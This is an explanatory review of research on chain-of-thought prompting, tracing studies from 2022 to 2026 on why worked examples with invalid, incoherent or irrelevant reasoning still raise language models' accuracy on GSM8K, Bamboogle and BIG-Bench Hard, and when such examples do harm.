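# "Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains": why chain-of-thought prompts with wrong reasoning still improve answers

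## Chain-of-thought prompting and the first tests with wrong examples, 2022

Chain-of-thought prompting raises a language model's accuracy by getting it to write intermediate steps before its answer. The prompt usually includes a few solved problems with their working. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) found that accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, rose almost as much when this working was logically invalid. In several experiments from 2022, researchers had already damaged the solved problems in various ways to find out which parts a model needs.

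### Prompts and worked examples

A language model estimates the probability of each possible continuation of a text. A user supplies a text, called the prompt, and the model extends it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This process doesn't change the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, so a prompt affects the model's output only while it is part of the input.

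A language model continues the text it receives, so a user can show it what to do by putting worked examples, each a question with its solution, before the question it has to solve. Before 2022 the solution was usually a bare answer, and the model would reply with a bare answer too. This is called answer-only prompting. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the working to the solutions. In one of its examples, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The answer-only version gives just the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought version first works out that 2 cans of 3 balls make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model was then asked about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After the answer-only example, it answered 27. After the chain-of-thought example, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered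 9.

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested OpenAI's model text-davinci-002 on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level arithmetic word problems. The model scored 15.6% with eight answer-only examples and 48.7% with eight that included the working. The researchers also tried zero-shot prompting, which uses no examples. The model scored 10.4% when they simply asked for the answer and 40.7% when they added the sentence "Let's think step by step", so most of the benefit was available without any solved problems.

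Wei and colleagues tested some simpler explanations of why writing the steps helps. To check whether the benefit came from extra computation alone, they had models produce a row of dots before the answer, as long as the equation needed to solve the problem. Accuracy was about the same as with answer-only prompting. Putting the reasoning after the answer did no better. Asking for just an equation helped little on GSM8K, though it did help on problems of one or two steps. Apparently the steps had to be in words and come before the answer. None of these variants tested whether the steps in the examples had to be correct.

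Most people would have expected a model that learns how to reason from its examples to learn little from invalid ones. Before testing this, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that a model shown invalid steps should gain little over answer-only prompting and might even do worse. There was already some reason for doubt, since Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) had found in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that random labels in the examples lowered models' scores by only 0 to 5 points on classification and multiple-choice tasks.

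### Greek letters and wrong sums

The first systematic study of the components of chain-of-thought examples appeared in September 2022. In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) divided worked examples into symbols (in arithmetic, the numbers), patterns (the equations) and text (the remaining words). They altered one of these at a time and measured accuracy, mainly on PaLM-62B, a Google model with 62 billion parameters.

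In one version they replaced the numbers in the examples with Greek letters. In one example, a boy called Shawn starts with 5 toys and gets 2 from each parent; in the new version, he starts with α toys and gets β from each. PaLM-62B scored 10.11% on GSM8K with answer-only prompting and 27.37% with ordinary chain-of-thought examples. With the Greek letters it scored 25.70%, which was not a statistically significant drop. Deleting the numbers altogether lowered accuracy to about 12%. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh concluded that the steps in an example mostly show the model what sort of thing to write and do little to teach it how to solve the problem.

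Wang and colleagues objected that most of these altered examples were still correct. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh had changed the questions to match the reasoning, so an example in which Shawn has α toys is valid algebra. The objection seems right, so the Greek-letter result is not evidence about *wrong* reasoning. It supports the narrower claim that examples need not contain the same kind of numbers as the question.

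The objection doesn't apply to one of their tests, which used examples with false equations like 5 + 3 = 7. With these examples, PaLM-62B still scored 24.39% on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues understandably considered this a limited way of being wrong, since an example that adds the right quantities but gets the sum wrong still demonstrates the right plan.

False examples did sharply lower accuracy on one of the tasks tested in 2022, which asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible, such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line." The worked examples name the player's sport and the sport to which the activity belongs, and the answer is yes if the two match. When Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh put in the wrong sport, accuracy fell from 93.67% to 46.02%, below the 71.08% scored with answer-only prompting, where the examples contain no reasoning. This is probably because matching the two sports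 is the task itself, and the false examples hid it, whereas an arithmetic problem is still obviously about arithmetic when an example contains a wrong sum. Madaan, Hermann and Yazdanbakhsh (2023) kept this interpretation in *What Makes Chain-of-Thought Prompting Effective?*, the later published version of the study, where they argue that whether examples need to be accurate depends on how much the model relies on them to identify the task.

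### Examples with no valid steps

Wang and colleagues wanted examples whose reasoning was wrong throughout. They worked mainly with text-davinci-002, which they tested on a random sample of 800 questions from the GSM8K test set and on all 125 questions of Bamboogle, which require a model to combine facts, for example to identify a given king's grandchild. For GSM8K they started from the eight worked examples of Wei and colleagues, lightly edited, and rewrote the reasoning in each one by hand. They kept the opening statements that repeat facts from the question and changed everything after them so that it no longer led to the answer.

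In one question, Leah had 32 chocolates and her sister had 42, and the task is to find how many are left after they ate 35. The valid example adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid example first calculates that the sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more chocolates than Leah, which is true but doesn't help answer the question. It then adds 10 and 35 to get 45, and subtracts 6, which has no basis in the question or the earlier steps, to get 39.

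The final answer is still right, as it is in seven of the eight invalid arithmetic examples. The exception is a problem about lost golf balls, which ends in 37 instead of 33. The GSM8K test therefore shows the effect of invalid steps but provides little evidence about wrong answers. The Bamboogle prompt had more wrong answers, with two in its four examples.

The model did much better than expected with invalid reasoning in its examples. On GSM8K it scored 15.4% with answer-only examples, 48.5% with valid reasoning and 39.5% with invalid reasoning. On Bamboogle its F1 scores were 20.6, 45.2 and 39.4, in the same order. F1 is a score out of 100 that gives partial credit for partly matching answers.

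How small a loss this is depends on the way one counts. Wang and colleagues reported that invalid examples achieve over 80 to 90% of the performance of valid ones, and 39.5 is indeed 81% of 48.5. But that ratio credits the invalid examples with questions that the model could answer anyway. By the same reckoning, answer-only prompting, with no reasoning at all, achieves 32% of the performance of chain-of-thought prompting. A fairer measure is the share of the gain kept:

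share of the gain kept = (accuracy with invalid examples − answer-only accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with valid examples − answer-only accuracy)

Prompts with invalid reasoning lost roughly a quarter of the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting. They kept about 73% of it on GSM8K ((39.5 − 15.4) ÷ (48.5 − 15.4)) and about 76% on Bamboogle (18.8 ÷ 24.6).

The question-by-question comparison points the same way. On 196 of the 800 GSM8K questions, the model answered correctly with only one of the two prompts, the valid one on 134 questions and the invalid one on 62. Wang and colleagues took the 62 as further evidence that the validity of the examples has no strong connection with the quality of the output. This is weak evidence, since two equally good prompts would presumably also produce different results on some questions. And if the prompts had been equally good, each should have led to the right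 answer on about 98 of the 196, give or take 7 or so; 134 is far outside that range. Rewording alone doesn't seem to be the cause, since accuracy moved only from 48.1% to 48.5% when Wang and colleagues edited the original examples without making them invalid. The invalid reasoning did lower accuracy, but the loss was modest compared with what the model gained from the invalid examples.

### What the model wrote

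Wang and colleagues read the outputs and found that a model given eight examples of bad reasoning hardly ever reasoned badly itself. When its final answer was right, the steps it wrote before the answer were almost always sound. Overall, they could not tell these outputs from those it wrote after valid examples.

To support this, they counted how many of the intermediate numbers in the GSM8K reference solutions appeared in the model's own steps. The share was 43.9% after valid examples and 39.8% after invalid ones, a ratio of about nine tenths. This ratio is less misleading than the one for final answers, because answer-only prompting produces no intermediate steps and so there is no baseline to subtract.

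The two prompts also led to similar mistakes. Wang and colleagues classified the errors on 20 questions that the model answered correctly only with the valid prompt and 20 that it answered correctly only with the invalid one. Misunderstanding the question accounted for 45% of the errors in one group and 55% in the other, and calculation errors accounted for 20% in both. The ten-point gap amounts to two questions, so samples this small could have hidden a moderate difference.

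### Relevance and coherence

If validity matters so little, either something else in the examples matters more or any text would do. Wang and colleagues noticed that even their invalid examples stayed on topic and progressed in an orderly way, so they defined two properties, *relevance* and *coherence*. Reasoning is relevant if it uses the same numbers, people and things as the question and attempts what the question asks. It is coherent if its steps come in the right order, so that no step depends on something introduced later.

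They then removed relevance and coherence one at a time, this time starting from the valid examples. They removed each from the numbers (or, in Bamboogle, the names), from the surrounding wording, and from both at once. Without relevance, the reasoning under the question about Leah's chocolates is about a woman called Patricia who is growing her hair to donate it. It adds 19 and 31 inches, subtracts 29, and gets 21. Without coherence, the reasoning is still about the chocolates, but its parts are shuffled, so it begins with 32 pieces left after 32 + 42 = 74 were eaten.

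| Reasoning in the worked examples | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Bamboogle F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (answer-only) | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Valid | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Invalid | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Numbers or names out of order | 35.8 | 37.4 |
| Wording out of order | 25.8 | 32.1 |
| No coherence (both out of order) | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| Irrelevant numbers or names | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| Irrelevant wording | 32.8 | 29.4 |
| No relevance (both irrelevant) | 11.0 | 23.9 |

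In the bottom row, the arithmetic in the passage about Patricia's hair is sound, but it solves a different problem from the one in the question. On GSM8K, the model did worse with examples of this kind than with examples that contained no reasoning. It scored about 28 points higher when the examples gave invalid reasoning about the right question.

The answer 21 is also wrong for the question about Leah, while the invalid examples mostly ended in right answers, so the wrong answer could explain part of the collapse. It cannot explain all of it, because accuracy still dropped by almost 16 points with examples in which only the wording was irrelevant, and those keep Leah's numbers and end in the correct 39.

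The model did copy irrelevance and disorder from its examples, though it did not copy invalid reasoning. Wang and colleagues read 20 outputs from the no-relevance condition and found 15 off topic, with cats and dogs or passengers and buses appearing in unrelated problems. When the wording of the examples was out of order, 14 of 20 outputs were also out of order.

### Teaching or eliciting

Wang and colleagues propose that the model had largely learned to reason about such problems during pretraining, the initial training on a very large body of text, and that the worked examples draw this ability out. The examples show the model a format, a series of ordered steps about the question, and the model fills it with the kind of reasoning it could already produce.

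Other models gave broadly similar results. On text-davinci-003, a stronger successor, GSM8K accuracy was 54.5% with valid examples, 51.5% with invalid ones and 15.2% with answer-only prompting, so the invalid examples kept 92% of the gain. On PaLM, which had no additional training in following instructions, they kept 76%. Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM whose further training included step-by-step solutions to both kinds of task. It scored 63.8% with valid examples, 64.4% with invalid ones and 64.5% with irrelevant ones, so the content of the examples made almost no difference on arithmetic. Wang and colleagues saw a drawback in this. Someone might give a model odd examples because they want odd output, and a model that relies so heavily on what it learned in training won't produce it.

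The zero-shot result of Kojima and colleagues is consistent with this. Given only an instruction to think step by step, text-davinci-002 scored 40.7% on the full GSM8K test set. Given eight invalid examples, it scored 39.5% on a sample of that set. The two experiments differ in some details, but the close scores suggest that the invalid examples helped about as much as the instruction. Valid examples added another 8 or 9 points in both comparisons, which is somewhat hard to explain if examples only elicit an ability the model already has. Either the model learns a little about reasoning from valid examples, or valid examples are better at eliciting that ability.

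Working at the same time, Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022) damaged worked examples in *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning* by masking intermediate results or replacing them with incorrect ones. Across three datasets, the damaged examples did worse than the complete ones, and the team concluded that models do rely on the actual steps. Yet many of the damaged examples still beat answer-only prompting, so the two teams differ more in which results they emphasize than in the data.

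Wang and colleagues tested a narrow range of tasks. They chose benchmarks on which chain-of-thought prompting was already known to help a great deal, and they left out symbolic puzzles, including some from BIG-Bench, because every step in those puzzles repeats the same wording, which leaves no real order to disturb. By 2023, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, critics were warning that this whole line of work relied on a few easy tasks. Calling GSM8K easy is a little unfair, since text-davinci-002 still got half the questions wrong with the best examples it was given, but the complaint about the number of tasks was hard to answer without testing more.

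## The 2023 experiment on BIG-Bench Hard

Schaeffer and colleagues addressed that complaint, which they attribute to unnamed critics, in a short paper for a workshop at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning. Difficulty could plausibly matter, because a model may only need to be prompted to write out its steps on an easy problem but might need to see a method that works on a hard one. If so, invalid examples should stop helping once the tasks become hard enough.

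### The benchmark

BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks that researchers from many institutions wrote to probe the limits of language models. By 2022 the largest version of PaLM had beaten the average human rater on 65% of them. In *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*, Suzgun, Scales and colleagues (2022) chose 23 tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater and called them BIG-Bench Hard. They also required each task to have more than 100 questions and simple scoring, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Most of the 23 tasks have 250 questions.

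About half of the tasks are algorithmic, meaning a fixed procedure solves them. In Navigate, the model reads a list of movements and decides whether they lead back to the starting point. In Web of Lies, it reads who accuses whom of lying and decides whether the last person tells the truth. The rest depend more on language and general knowledge. In Ruin Names, the model decides which small change to the name of a film or musician is funny. The set also includes the sports task on which false examples did more harm than good in Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's study.

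These tasks were hard for models that had to answer directly. Suzgun and colleagues wrote three worked examples for each task and tested three families of models again. Synced's *Google & Stanford Team Applies Chain-of-Thought Prompting to Surpass Human Performance* (2022), a news article on the study, reports that with these examples PaLM beat the average human rater on 10 of the 23 tasks, OpenAI's InstructGPT on 15 and OpenAI's Codex on 17. The tasks were therefore hard largely because the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, which makes the benchmark a good place to test what kind of reasoning the examples need.

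Codex averaged 56.6% with answer-only prompting and 73.9% with the worked examples. The gain varied widely across tasks, as selected scores from *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* (2023) show.

| Task | Answer-only (%) | Valid worked examples (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking Shuffled Objects | 24.1 | 84.5 | +60.4 |
| Object Counting | 45.2 | 93.2 | +48.0 |
| Multistep Arithmetic | 1.2 | 47.6 | +46.4 |
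| Navigate | 50.4 | 96.4 | +46.0 |
| Web of Lies | 51.6 | 95.2 | +43.6 |
| Sports Understanding | 72.8 | 97.6 | +24.8 |
| Boolean Expressions | 88.4 | 92.8 | +4.4 |
| Ruin Names | 75.2 | 68.4 | −6.8 |
| Causal Judgement | 63.6 | 54.0 | −9.6 |
| Word Sorting | 50.4 | 40.4 | −10.0 |
| Average of all 23 tasks | 56.6 | 73.9 | +17.3 |

The top five tasks in the table account for about three fifths of the total gain. Worked examples raised Codex's average from 45.9% to 74.4% on the algorithmic tasks but only from 66.4% to 73.5% on the language tasks, and they lowered accuracy on six of the 23 tasks. When valid reasoning doesn't improve accuracy on a task, a similar score with invalid reasoning is weak evidence about whether validity matters, so the benchmark provides rather fewer than 23 useful tests of that question.

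Leading models had passed 90% on BIG-Bench Hard by 2025, but small models still do much better when they write out their reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports results on 25 tasks, including Navigate and Web of Lies. LLaMA 3.1 8B averaged 46% when it answered directly and 69% when it reasoned first, while Qwen 2.5 7B's average rose from 52% to 77%.

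### How the invalid examples were wrong

Schaeffer and colleagues tested one model, Codex, the strongest of the three in the earlier study. For each task, they compared three prompts with three examples each: answer-only examples, the worked examples of Suzgun and colleagues, and an invalid version of those worked examples. They scored only the final answer, which had to match the reference answer exactly.

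To make the invalid prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues kept the questions and final answers and rewrote the reasoning in between. They did this once for each task and did not try to improve the results, a process they summarised on their conference poster as "Write, run, done." This strengthens the finding, because if they had tried many invalid prompts and kept the best, a high score might have resulted from that selection.

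Their example from the Boolean Expressions task asks for the value of

not ( ( not not True ) )

The valid and invalid versions both begin with "Let's think step by step" and state the rules correctly (brackets first, then "not", then "and", then "or") before they diverge.

In the valid version, A stands for the contents of the inner bracket, "not not True". Since "not True" is False, A is "not False", which is True. The whole expression is therefore "not True", so the answer is False.

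The invalid version shortens "not not True" to "not True" on the grounds that English does not permit multiple negatives. English grammar has no bearing on Boolean logic, and the change turns the value of the bracket from True to False. The expression is now "not (not True)", which equals True, so finishing the problem correctly from here would give the wrong answer. But the example applies the same rule again and shortens "not (not True)" to "not True". This second error reverses the value again, which cancels the first. The last line then correctly evaluates "not True" as False, which is the right answer to the original problem.

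The rule reduces any string of "nots" to a single one, so it gives the right value only when the number of "nots" is odd. A model that followed it would evaluate "not not True" as False. In principle, then, one could check the steps Codex wrote to see whether it had picked up the rule.

Like the valid example, this invalid one ends in the right answer, uses the same format and stays on the subject. In Wang and colleagues' terms, it is relevant, and its steps come in a sensible order. It also includes the rules for the task, and a reader could solve the next problem from those alone. The experiment therefore tested whether the steps in an example have to follow logically, while keeping most of the other helpful features.

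Kojima and colleagues had found that one of those features, the sentence "Let's think step by step", raises accuracy a great deal even without examples. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test a prompt with this sentence alone, or one with irrelevant reasoning, so their comparison cannot show how much the invalid steps themselves contributed.

The Boolean example is also a slightly weak illustration. Codex already got 88.4% of these questions right with answer-only prompting, and valid reasoning added 4.4 points. The scores for valid and invalid reasoning would therefore have looked close even if invalid reasoning had produced no gain at all.

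### Invalid examples came close to valid ones

Schaeffer and colleagues first checked their setup by repeating the earlier comparison of answer-only prompts with valid worked examples. Then they added the invalid ones. Averaged over the tasks, valid examples did best, invalid examples did nearly as well, and answer-only prompts did worst. Results varied widely from task to task. The clearest exception to the general benefit of worked examples is Word Sorting, where the model puts a list of words in order. Valid examples had lowered Codex's score on that task by ten points in the published results.

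The finding largely answers the critics. The experiment covered far more tasks than the 2022 experiments, including many on which Codex did poorly without written reasoning. On average, examples with invalid logic helped nearly as much as examples with valid logic, which would need explaining if examples helped by teaching valid logic.

The paper presents its results as charts and gives no averages in the text, so they can't be compared exactly with the experiments of Wang and colleagues, in which text-davinci-002 kept three quarters of the gain. The published Codex scores do suggest how to interpret "close behind". Valid examples added 17.3 points, so losing a quarter of that gain would lower the score by only about 4 points, which would look like a near tie on a chart from 0 to 100. The BIG-Bench Hard result is therefore compatible with invalid reasoning causing a real but modest loss,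 as the GSM8K results also indicated.

Schaeffer and colleagues describe the result more strongly in some places than in others. They call the gains "equivalent" in the title and similar in the abstract, but in the text they place the invalid examples close behind the valid ones. In an online summary, they even wrote that invalid prompts "can be as effective as" valid ones. That may well be true of particular tasks, but "close behind" best describes the average.

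"Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains" concludes that the improvement comes from covariates of valid reasoning, meaning features that normally accompany it in an example, such as format, length or vocabulary. This conclusion is a bit too strong if valid examples still did better, because validity may account for the remaining difference. But the experiment supports the claim that most of the benefit comes from something other than validity, at least for Codex with these prompts.

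### Mistakes in the valid examples

While rewriting the worked examples, Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that some of the supposedly valid ones already contained mistakes. They reported errors in three tasks, and the benchmark's creators confirmed them.

In Multistep Arithmetic, one example correctly writes the product (−41) × (−3), then rewrites it as (−61) × (−3) and gives the answer as 123. That is right for −41, but −61 × −3 is 183. In Navigate, an example gives the wrong coordinates for a position along the route. In Web of Lies, a person called Vina briefly becomes "Vine". "Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains" lists this as a logical error, but as quoted it is a misspelt name, and the logic is sound if both names refer to the same person.

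Cohen and Cohen (2024), in *Watch Your Steps*, also corrected wrong coordinates in Navigate before using the prompts. They found another mistake in Movie Recommendation, where an example splits the film title *They Shoot Horses, Don't They?* across two answer options.

The prompts worked despite these errors. The three tasks in which Schaeffer and colleagues found errors are among the five on which Codex gained most from worked examples, with improvements of 44 to 46 points each. This is a small natural experiment that supports their thesis, but the evidence is weak. Few of the benchmark's 69 worked examples (three for each of 23 tasks) contain errors, and an isolated slip in an otherwise correct solution is a much milder fault than an invented rule about English negatives. The errors also mean that the "valid" condition is not entirely valid, but they are too few to affect the comparison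 much.

### How far the evidence reaches

Schaeffer and colleagues reported no significance test, but this matters less for the average across tasks than for individual tasks. A rough calculation suggests that a 5-point gap between two prompts on a single task of about 250 questions could easily be due to chance. Over 23 tasks these chance differences mostly cancel out, and the average gap should be accurate to within about 2 points. If the gaps between the three prompts were larger than that, their ranking is unlikely to be due to which questions the benchmark contains.

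The choice of examples is a bigger source of uncertainty, because the team wrote only one invalid prompt per task. Cohen and Cohen showed that rewording examples can greatly change accuracy on individual tasks, in either direction. They rewrote the reasoning in the benchmark's worked examples as traces of a Python-like program, then tested both versions on one of Anthropic's Sonnet models. Average accuracy barely changed, from 85.5% with the ordinary examples to 86.4% with the traces. But accuracy rose from 73.7% to 87.9% on Multistep Arithmetic and from 85.8% to 97.9% on Hyperbaton, which tests adjective order, and fell from 53.3% to 40.0% on Geometric Shapes.

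Here only the form of the reasoning changed, yet scores on some tasks changed by more than 12 points. So if an invalid prompt did much better or worse than a valid one on a single task, the difference in validity may not be the cause. Two prompts with similar averages may also have quite different effects on individual tasks. A second set of invalid examples, written by someone else, would have been a useful check.

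Relying on one model also limits the result because *Chain-of-Thought Hub* (Fu, Ou and colleagues, 2023) classes Codex as a base model, meaning one that has been pretrained but not trained further to follow instructions. That further training can matter. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the content of the arithmetic examples made almost no difference to Flan-PaLM, which had been trained this way. Other models probably also benefit from invalid examples on hard tasks, though by different amounts.

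More importantly, Schaeffer and colleagues did not report whether the reasoning Codex wrote was valid. Wang and colleagues had read their model's outputs and found mostly sound steps, which suggests that Codex also ignored the bad logic and reasoned properly. If so, the examples only prompted it to use an ability it already had. But Codex could also have written invalid steps and still given the right answers, as the Boolean example does, in which case the logic of those steps did not produce its answers.

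Exact-match scoring cannot distinguish these cases. Fu and colleagues, who also scored only final answers, defended this by arguing that a model whose steps are very wrong is less likely to reach the right answer. That assumption is sensible for ordinary prompts but much less safe when every example in the prompt reaches a right answer through wrong steps, because a model that imitated the examples faithfully would do the same.

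Schaeffer and colleagues ended by asking why models are so tolerant of invalid examples, and what features of the data or the prompt cause a model to produce inconsistent or invalid output. They also asked whether it matters how wrong the examples are or how many are wrong, and which other properties of valid examples a model is sensitive to. Their experiment could not show whether the amount of error matters, because it compared only one valid set of examples with one invalid set.

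## Why wrong examples can help, and when they do harm, 2024 to 2026

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that Codex tolerated invalid examples, but they could not explain why. The explanation depends on what a model gets from worked examples, and there are two main views on that.

### Recognition and learning

Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed that the examples mainly draw out skills the model already has, so it only has to recognise the task and the format. Another view is that the model also learns the method in the examples. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, called the first process task recognition and the second task learning, and tried to measure them separately.

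They used 16 classification datasets, with tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They tested recognition alone by giving the examples random labels, so the model could see the kind of task but could not learn which reviews were positive. They tested learning alone by removing the instructions and replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers, so the model had to work out from the examples what each number meant. With random labels, accuracy was about the same regardless of model size or the number of examples. With arbitrary numbers, small models did poorly, but the largest ones improved steadily as the number of examples rose to 32.

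So models do both, and they learn more when they are larger and have more examples. Pan and colleagues did not test written reasoning, but their distinction leads to predictions about it. If examples help almost entirely through recognition, invalid ones should do little harm as long as the task and format are clear, and forty should do no more harm than four. Examples of any kind should also become unnecessary once a model writes out its steps without them. If learning matters too, invalid examples should do the most harm when the model doesn't already know a method, and the harm should grow with the number of examples.

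Min and colleagues had noted a related limit in 2022. If examples only help a model identify a task it has already learned, they may not work at all for a task it hasn't learned.

### Wrong steps in unfamiliar arithmetic

In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024), Zhou, Tao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, on addition in base 9. This works like ordinary addition, except that the digits run from 0 to 8 and sums carry at nine instead of ten. One of their examples adds 86 and 57. The last digits, 6 and 7, make 13, which is one nine and 4 left over, so the answer ends in 4 and the 1 carries. The first digits, 8 and 5, plus the carried 1 make 14, which is one nine and 5 left over, so the answer is 154.

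Zhou and colleagues kept these steps and the answer but inserted wrong steps between them, such as "5 + 9 = 14", which is true in ordinary arithmetic but doesn't belong in a base-9 calculation. Each prompt had three examples, each with eight correct steps and two, four or six wrong ones.

With correct examples, GPT-3.5 got 46.4% of the questions right. Two wrong steps per example lowered this to 23.2%, four to 10.1% and six to 6.0%, slightly worse than the 7.2% the model scored with no examples. Schaeffer and colleagues had asked whether it matters how wrong the examples are, and on this task it clearly does.

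The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy on all five tasks, averaged over the three amounts of error. The last column uses accuracy without examples as the baseline instead of answer-only accuracy.

| Task | No examples (%) | Correct examples (%) | Examples with wrong steps (%) | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 addition | 7.2 | 46.4 | 13.1 | 15% |
| Base-11 addition | 5.5 | 23.9 | 8.1 | 14% |
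| Turning commands into actions | 8.8 | 32.7 | 26.0 | 72% |
| The same, with longer sequences | 0.0 | 9.2 | 6.6 | 72% |
| Family relations | 40.0 | 45.7 | 32.8 | None |

Wrong examples should do more harm on unfamiliar tasks. A model has seen many correct solutions to ordinary word problems, so it can solve a new one even if the prompt contains nonsense. It has seen much less base-9 arithmetic, so it has to get more of the method from the prompt. Ordinary addition, which it does know, gives the wrong answer, and the inserted steps push it toward using that method.

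Other results from the study suggest that the model was learning the method. GPT-3.5's accuracy on base-9 addition rose from 24.8% with one correct example to 46.4% with three, but fell from 11.3% with one of the most corrupted examples to 6.0% with three. The January 2024 version of Google's Gemini Pro improved much more with correct examples, and its accuracy also fell further when the examples were wrong. It scored 12.7% without examples, 88.0% with correct ones and about 21% when each example had four wrong steps.

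Unfamiliarity cannot fully explain when wrong examples do harm. GPT-3.5 was also very poor at turning commands into actions without examples, yet it kept most of the gain from examples when their steps were wrong. Perhaps the wrong steps had no strong competing habit, like ordinary addition, to trigger. On family relations, which GPT-3.5 already handled fairly well, examples with wrong steps made it perform worse than having no examples.

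The effect also depends on whether the bad material replaces the right reasoning or only interrupts it. In the 2022 experiments, examples with irrelevant reasoning did more damage than invalid ones. But when Zhou and colleagues inserted irrelevant facts, such as the names of the five oceans, and left the correct method in place, accuracy on base-9 addition fell only to 32.1% on average, compared with 13.1% with wrong steps. A sentence about oceans is presumably easier to ignore than a plausible but wrong calculation.

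### From four examples to forty

Schaeffer and colleagues had also asked whether the number of incorrect examples matters. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, tested this on open models from 2024 with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They used GSM8K, questions about dates, and a coin-flip task in which the model says whether a coin is still heads up after various people have or haven't flipped it. They took the handful of examples used in earlier studies and added 40 more for each task, written by GPT-4.

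They then made the reasoning wrong but kept the right answers. They swapped plus with minus and times with divide in the GSM8K examples. They also moved dates by 30 days in the date questions and changed flips to non-flips in the coin-flip examples.

With four or five examples, false reasoning made hardly any difference, as in the earlier studies. With 40 examples, false reasoning cut accuracy roughly in half on GSM8K and the date questions. This fits the idea that a model relies mostly on what it already knows when it has a few examples, and follows the examples more as their number grows.

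Accuracy on coin flips stayed fairly stable. Yang and colleagues suggest that, because the only possible answers were "yes" and "no", the model could associate the right answers with patterns in the questions without using the reasoning. They did not test this directly, but a companion experiment supports it. When they kept the reasoning correct and reversed the final answers, accuracy fell faster on coin flips than on the other tasks, apparently because the model learned to give the opposite answer.

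The errors in these examples were unusually regular. Forty solutions that all swap plus with minus follow a consistent rule, which a model could learn more easily than anything in forty unrelated mistakes. The result shows that many invalid examples can do serious harm, but a large set of varied errors might do less.

In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect with a different kind of error. They gave geometry problems to two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, released in 2025, which reason at length before answering. In the corrupted prompts, every example kept its own question and answer but had the reasoning from the first example.

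| Model | Reasoning in the examples | 16 examples (%) | 128 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Matching | 57.62 | 67.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | Copied from the first example | 57.62 | 65.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | Matching | 66.17 | 73.07 |
| Qwen3-14B | Copied from the first example | 67.01 | 70.56 |

Chung and colleagues take the gaps at 128 examples as evidence that the models learn procedures from the reasoning. The gaps are in the right direction, but at 1 to 3 points they could easily be due to chance. The models also improved with more examples even when the reasoning did not match the question. From 16 to 128 examples, Qwen3-8B gained 9.4 points with matching reasoning and 8.1 with mismatched reasoning, while Qwen3-14B gained 6.9 and 3.6. Reasoning under the wrong question is also obviously out of place, so 128 such examples may be easier for a model to disregard than forty solutions with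 swapped signs.

### Models that no longer need examples

The 2022 and 2023 experiments used models that gained a great deal from worked examples. By 2025, many models did not, at least in mathematics. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, released in 2024, on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. With an instruction to reason step by step and no examples, the models usually did at least as well as with eight examples.

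The examples at first seemed to help only because of how the answers were scored. The models were told to put the answer in a box, but the scoring program took the last number in the output. Models that had seen examples usually ended with the answer, so the program scored them accurately more often. The examples had mostly taught the models how to present an answer, and their advantage disappeared once Cheng and colleagues corrected the program.

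Cheng and colleagues also damaged the examples far more than anyone had in 2022. They replaced half of the words with "XXX", shuffled all the words, or replaced every word with "XXX", and in most cases accuracy hardly changed. Intact examples had not improved accuracy in these tests, so damaging them could not remove a gain. The models could evidently recognise the task from the question and the instruction alone.

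Weaker and older models still benefited from examples. LLaMA 2 7B and the original Qwen-7B, both from 2023, improved clearly, and so did the very small LLaMA 3.2 1B. So the early results were probably right for the models of the time.

Giving LLaMA 3.1 8B eight examples changed what it wrote on GSM8K, though not in a way that helped on average. It got 183 questions wrong without the examples and 182 with them, but only 91 questions were wrong both times. Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that strong models tend to ignore examples is therefore slightly overstated.

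Examples can also do harm. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested Mathstral, a small model that Mistral trained for mathematics and released in 2024. On GSM8K it scored 83.8% when given only the question, and at most 74.2% with human-written examples from the benchmark's training set. It scored up to 83.6% with examples it had written from the question alone, and up to 85.5% with examples it had written after the prompt "Let's think step by step". The human-written solutions were correct, so Mathstral probably did worse because it adopted their style, which suited it less well than its own.

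Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model of similar size and date, still did better with some prompting. It scored 67.3% with only the question and 80.3% with the best human-written examples, but adding just "Let's think step by step" to the question raised its score to 81.4%. Leading models now answer nearly all GSM8K questions correctly, so these scores are useful only for comparing prompts.

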